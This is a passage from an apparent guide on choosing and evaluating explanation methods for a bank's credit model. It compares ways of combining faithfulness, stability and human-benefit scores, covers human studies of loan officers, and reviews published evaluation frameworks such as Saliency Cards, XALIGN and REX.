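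Technical scores have predicted people's performance poorly, so the analyst should use them more to reject bad methods than to choose the best one. Suppose five versions of SHAP and one counterfactual method pass step 2. If the analyst keeps the two highest-scoring methods, the officers might get two versions of SHAP that they could hardly tell apart. The analyst will learn more from the trial if it includes the best version of each form of explanation.

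Going back also uses up test material. If the analyst redesigns a display after seeing which files confused the officers and then tests it on the same files, the new result will overstate how well the display works. Each repeat of step 5 needs new files and preferably new officers.

Monitoring is harder for loans than for many other decisions because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Stumpf and colleagues mention this gap as an obstacle to checking fairness, and it also makes explanations harder to monitor. One workaround is to add 20 invented files with known errors to the officers' queue each month. If officers caught 60% of such errors in the trial, they should catch about 12 of the 20. At that rate, they would catch six or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a result that low would justify a new study.

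### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose the analyst has run every test on three methods and rejected none. Faithfulness here is the share of denials in which the entry ranked first has the largest effect on the model's score. Stability is the share in which a rerun ranks the same entry first. Human benefit is how much more accurate officers are with the explanation than with the model's decision alone, scaled so that 1 is the largest gain the analyst thinks possible.

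| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Human benefit | Average, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.667 | **0.76** |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.733** | 0.60 |

The same measurements can support any of the three methods, depending on the weights and the minimum scores the analyst sets. With equal weights, C wins. If the analyst also requires a faithfulness score of at least 0.6, C drops out and B narrowly beats A. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria have 0.2 each, A wins.

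The analyst could instead report every method that no other method beats on every criterion, which economists call the Pareto set. A, B and C all belong to it. A is the most faithful, C has the highest stability and human benefit, and B beats C on faithfulness and A on human benefit. A fourth method with scores of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55 would not belong, because B beats it on all three criteria. Reporting the Pareto set requires no weights, but somebody still has to choose from it. The set also grows as the analyst adds criteria, since even a poor method is likely to be best on one of them.

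A weighted sum produces a choice, but it lets strength on one property offset weakness on another. Under equal weights, C's lead of 0.30 over B in human benefit exactly cancels its deficit of 0.30 in faithfulness, so C wins on stability, which may be the property the officers care about least. Weighted sums can also fail to select balanced methods. If stability keeps a weight of 0.2, B wins only when the weight on faithfulness is between 0.45 and 0.46. C wins below that range and A wins above it.

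A minimum threshold prevents this kind of compensation. It suits faithfulness here because C directs officers to the wrong entry in six files out of ten, and greater stability doesn't make those explanations true. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, also argue that a useful explanation must reach a minimum level of both faithfulness and intelligibility (how well its users can understand it). They don't say where the minimum lies, and it can change which method is chosen. With thresholds of 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.5 for human benefit, only B passes, so the analyst needs no weights. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.75, only A passes.

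Under a threshold of 0.60, a score of 0.59 fails and 0.60 passes, although measurement error could easily account for the difference. With 400 test denials, a faithfulness of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.65. The analyst can allow for this by requiring the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold. B passes this test because its interval starts just above 0.65.

A weighted sum also depends on how the analyst scales the scores. A common approach assigns a score of 1 to the best method and 0 to the worst on each criterion. The equal-weight averages then become 0.44 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.67 for C. With the faithfulness threshold, the choice changes from B to A, because the scaling turns B's 0.05 deficit in stability into a third of the range.

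Researchers have proposed several combined scores, but the weights in them can be hard to see. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa's 2025 doctoral project, combines a fidelity score with a score for simplicity and coverage, and lets users adjust the weight of each. The score for simplicity and coverage measures the distance from an ideal method that explains every case with as few features as possible. A method that explains 90% of cases with five features each gets the same result as one that explains 95% with ten, so one extra feature can count against a method as much as one lost percentage point of coverage, and users can't adjust that trade-off. In preliminary work, Moustafa used the fidelity score to compare LIME with Anchors on artificial data. The two component scores are both technical, so the combined score leaves out human benefit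 whatever weights users choose.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) avoids the scaling problem by using ranks for complexity, stability and faithfulness. It weights several methods' explanations by these ranks and merges them into one. This worked well with a weighted sum and with TOPSIS, a procedure that favours candidates close to an imaginary one with the best result on every criterion. Merging made the explanations more robust in tests on five datasets, but that isn't evidence that people make better decisions with them. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so B's small deficit in stability would count as much as a large one.

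A more basic difficulty is that most criteria were designed to evaluate a single method, so it isn't obvious how to use them to compare several. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) identified this problem after examining fifteen literature surveys. It found four commonly accepted groups of criteria: performance, appropriate trust, satisfaction and fidelity. Three of these can rise or fall together when an explanation persuades people, so adding up their scores may count the same effect several times.

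### Who should set the weights, and when

Anyone who has seen the scores for A, B and C can choose weights that make their favourite win. They also have many criteria to choose from. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. The bank should therefore settle the criteria, weights, thresholds and scaling in step 1 and write down a reason for each. If a result later shows that the rule was bad, the analyst can change it, but should report the winner under both versions and confirm the new choice on fresh files.

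The analyst can't set the weights from technical knowledge alone. Officers know how much time a misleading entry wastes, and compliance staff know which reasons the bank must be able to defend. Applicants bear much of the harm from a mistaken denial but seldom have a say, so the bank could ask a consumer group to represent them. A supplier selling one of the methods has an interest in the result and shouldn't set the weights. Liao and colleagues found that experts and end users had different priorities, which is why it matters to ask several groups.

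Few people know what a weight of 0.6 means, so the analyst can ask about a concrete trade-off: if the explanation named the wrong entry in ten more files out of 100, how much would human benefit have to rise to make up for it? Equal weights imply a rise of 0.1, while weights of 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.2 for human benefit imply a rise of 0.3. Someone who says that no rise would be enough wants a minimum threshold for faithfulness.

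The importance of each result should depend on the use. For an auditor, Stumpf and colleagues set aside human–AI performance and reliance, and prioritize the auditor's actual understanding, along with fidelity, stability, coverage and self-reported trust. Lago and colleagues leave thresholds to be set for each application, because one medical task may need high consistency and another better fidelity.

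If the groups can't agree on weights, the analyst can calculate the result with each group's weights. The disagreement doesn't matter if the same method scores highest every time. If C scores highest with the officers' weights and A with the compliance staff's, a manager has to choose between the two methods. The report should make clear that this choice is about priorities, since both groups accept the measurements.

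### Faithful but unhelpful, or helpful but unfaithful

Method A is faithful but helps officers little. If the simulated users in step 4 could find outdated incomes from A's explanations and the officers couldn't, the presentation is probably at fault. Lago and colleagues cite an example from Fuxin and colleagues, who tested structured attention graphs, an alternative to heat maps. Participants took 140% longer on average to process the graphs and answer questions. After the researchers added interactive arrows that highlighted similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. Participants were still about 70% slower than the baseline, which would be a serious problem for an officer with three minutes per file.

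If the software failed too, a new display is unlikely to help, and the analyst needs a method that answers a different question. For example, officers may need a counterfactual about income when A only lists contributions. Officers may also already use the model's decision well, which leaves little for any explanation to improve.

Method C is more worrying because an unfaithful explanation can raise accuracy simply by persuading people to accept more of the model's decisions. Suppose the model is right in 90% of the trial's files, and officers deciding alone are right in 70%. Without an explanation, officers accept 60% of the model's decisions, right or wrong, and decide the rest themselves, so their accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%. If a convincing explanation raises acceptance to 90%, accuracy rises to 88%.

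If the economy changes and the model is right only half the time, officers who see no explanation will be right 58% of the time and those who see the convincing one 52%. So the explanation now reduces accuracy by six points, as much as it increased it in the trial.

In the trial, officers accepted 90% of the model's mistakes with the explanation, up from 60% without it, but the large number of correct decisions hid this warning in the average. The analyst should therefore measure human benefit separately for the files the model gets wrong. Including more of these files than usual makes that measurement more precise. If C also helps officers catch mistakes, the analyst should find out what they are responding to. They may be responding to something other than the stated reasons, such as the look of the explanation, which the bank could perhaps offer as an honest warning signal.

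When an explanation is faithful but implausible, as with the change of address, the analyst should send the case to a developer instead of looking for a more reassuring explanation. Pinto and Paquette also treat such cases as evidence of a problem with the model. Their claim that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility seems too strong, given the earlier example of a model that recognised a bee by the flowers around it.

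### Testing a medical-imaging framework

Lago and colleagues set out four criteria, applied in order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A method has to pass the first three before medical experts see it. To show how the technical criteria work, they compared two saliency methods on a network trained to detect breast lesions. Eigen CAM highlights the main patterns in the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each contributes to the prediction.

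The test used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion, so the researchers knew each lesion's exact location. The network had trained on lesions with a 7 mm radius, and they tested it on 5 mm lesions to make it less accurate.

- Heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable.
- Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's.
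- Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. Its maps changed when the researchers disturbed the network or the image, and the network's accuracy fell too. When they masked the region that Eigen CAM marked most strongly, accuracy held up.

One of their examples is less convincing. When they removed the most strongly marked region from an image, the prediction stayed the same but the heat map changed a lot, and they interpreted this as higher fidelity. In a test of dependence, the unchanged prediction would be evidence against the map, because the network evidently didn't need that region.

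The order of the tests can also rule out explanations that some users need. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A heat map that correctly marked this background would be faithful, but it would fail the plausibility test and never reach the fidelity test. The framework is for clinicians, who may have no use for such a map, but the hospital's developer is looking for this fault. Testing consistency first could also rule out a faithful explanation, though the risk is smaller, because a faithful explanation sometimes has to change when the input changes slightly.

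Lago and colleagues set no acceptance thresholds and didn't test usefulness. Their results therefore support choosing Ablation CAM for a study with radiologists but don't show that it would help them.

### Cards, labels and checklists

Other researchers have focused on what a report about an explanation method should contain. *Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes summarizing each saliency method under ten attributes in three groups: how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people interpret the result. A user study supplied a practical example of each attribute. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes ratings for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness and faithfulness, which it compares to a nutrition label. The ideal ratings depend on the audience, so a developer who is debugging needs high faithfulness while an ordinary user needs only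 medium. The officers' case shows why accepting medium faithfulness for ordinary users is risky, because the officers are less able than a developer to notice a false explanation.

Lago and colleagues' scorecard adds the context of use, known failures and the design of any validation study. The bank could then record, for example, that a method works for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

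The checklist by Sarpong and Commey is more specific, but it covers only feature attributions. Its ten items fall into three blocks:

| Block | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the score it explains; what counts as a feature and how the display alters the numbers; the baseline |
| The method | What "removing" a feature means; the path or sampling design; the mathematical guarantees; the number of samples, random seeds and remaining error |
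| The evidence | Results of a scrambling test; at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric; known weaknesses that apply |

Their worked example, which is close to the bank's problem, uses SHAP attributions for a credit-risk model with 14 features. The attributions are calculated exactly, without sampling error, against a baseline of 1,000 training records. They report an infidelity of 0.012 and warn that the method understates the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio because the two are correlated (0.71). The example omits the stability metric that the checklist requires. The infidelity figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the infidelity of random attributions.

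None of the ten checklist items concerns people, so an analyst could complete them all for a method that officers can't understand. The bank should add the results of the human study, alongside those of the control group, and the weights or thresholds used to make the final choice.

### Planning studies and comparing explanations side by side

Stumpf and colleagues give more attention to the human study. Seminar participants designed three such studies but didn't run any of them. The tasks were classifying tumour images, screening job applicants and choosing which patient gets an intensive care bed.

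In the intensive care design, nurses first choose a patient without help. They then see the AI's ranking, either alone or with one of two kinds of explanation, and make a final choice. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the designers planned to report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations.

The tumour design is meant to test whether explanations help experts improve a model. Experts correct the AI's labels, some without explanations, and the researchers then retrain the model and measure its accuracy. The designers suggest 20 images with three AI mistakes, because more mistakes might destroy the experts' trust. But a participant can then follow only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the mistakes, so the study would need many participants to measure over-reliance precisely. This is a weakness because specialists are hard to recruit.

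*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users compare explanations themselves. Its software shows rules from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) beside attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP. On a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the rules and all three attribution methods linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk. For applicants with other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite.

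An analyst can use such a conflict to decide where to look, but not to determine which explanation is wrong. The software counts how many rules include a range of values, whereas an attribution measures how far those values move the prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can appear in many rules that affect hardly any applicants. Agreement among the attributions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions of SHAP estimate similar quantities.

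Three specialists tried the software on weather data. All of them thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction. The meteorologist, who had little background in explainable AI, found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure over-trust directly. Nobody has yet tested the final step, in which users act on a conflict by improving the model or data.

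| Framework | What researchers tried it on | Evidence that decisions improve |
|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Two saliency methods on 150 synthetic mammograms | None: usefulness not tested |
| *Saliency Cards* | A user study of the attributes | None: the study was about choosing and discussing methods |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Three study designs | None: studies not run |
| Kathirgamanathan and colleagues | Credit and weather data, with three specialists | Opinions only |
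| Sarpong and Commey | Two worked examples | None |

The bank can still use these frameworks to avoid omissions, but following one doesn't guarantee a better choice.

### Withholding poor explanations

A method that scores well on average may still give some applicants very poor explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues propose withholding these explanations, along with the predictions they explain, and built a system called REX to do this. People label a sample of explanations as good or poor, and REX learns to predict the labels from the attributions and their faithfulness and stability scores. When REX predicts that an explanation is poor, it passes the case to a person.

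On five datasets with simulated labels, REX ranked a good explanation above a poor one between 67% and 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this task was easy because the labels depended partly on the same faithfulness and stability scores that REX received as inputs.

In a harder test, Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people online to rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will be a goal. They collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations, then dropped careless raters and explanations on which raters disagreed. REX scored 0.64, while the best alternative scored 0.53. The model's confidence in its prediction scored only 0.46, so a bank couldn't find poor explanations by looking for uncertain predictions.

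REX's 0.64 is a modest result. The ratings recorded whether people agreed with an explanation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If the bank's model penalised a recent change of address, officers would probably label those explanations as poor, and REX would learn to withhold them. An officer would then decide the case without the faulty prediction, which protects the applicant. But this hides evidence of the fault unless the bank sends the withheld explanations to a developer.

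Stradiotti and colleagues didn't measure whether withholding the model's advice improves decisions, and REX doesn't aim to make the remaining predictions more accurate. Suppose officers get 70% of cases right alone and 80% right with the model. If the advice is as good on the withheld files as on the others, withholding it on 100 files means ten fewer correct decisions. The bank gains only if the advice is much less useful on those files. It can test this by comparing officers' decisions on a sample of those files with and without the advice.

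### No explanation, or a readable model

The analyst should treat "no explanation" as a candidate in the human study as well as a control. This option has no faithfulness or stability score to put in a weighted sum, so the analyst has to compare it with the other candidates on decisions, time and cost. Suppose an explanation raises officers' accuracy by one point, with a confidence interval from −3 to +5, and adds a minute to each file. Unless a larger trial finds a clearer benefit, the bank would do better to show officers only the model's decision, though the law may still require it to give applicants an explanation.

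A readable model, such as the bank's scoring rule, avoids most doubts about faithfulness but still needs a study with people. Pinto and Paquette argue that users of such a model still depend on some explanation of it, even if only a list of weights and their meanings.

They are testing this with a neural network that is designed to be readable and detects students who exploit a tutoring program's feedback to avoid learning. A questionnaire shows the network's patterns as coloured grids. Participants match a student's actions to the patterns to predict the network's output, then pick a change that would alter that output. Pinto and Paquette point out that people could succeed by matching shapes, without knowing what the features mean. An officer might likewise add up the points correctly and not notice that the income figure is out of date.

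To choose between a readable model and a more accurate one, the bank should compare how accurate officers' decisions are with each. Suppose a complex model on its own is right in 82% of cases and the scoring rule in 80%. Officers might reach 83% with the complex model and its explanations, but 84% with the scoring rule, because they can see when its result depends on a doubtful income figure. The bank should then use the scoring rule.
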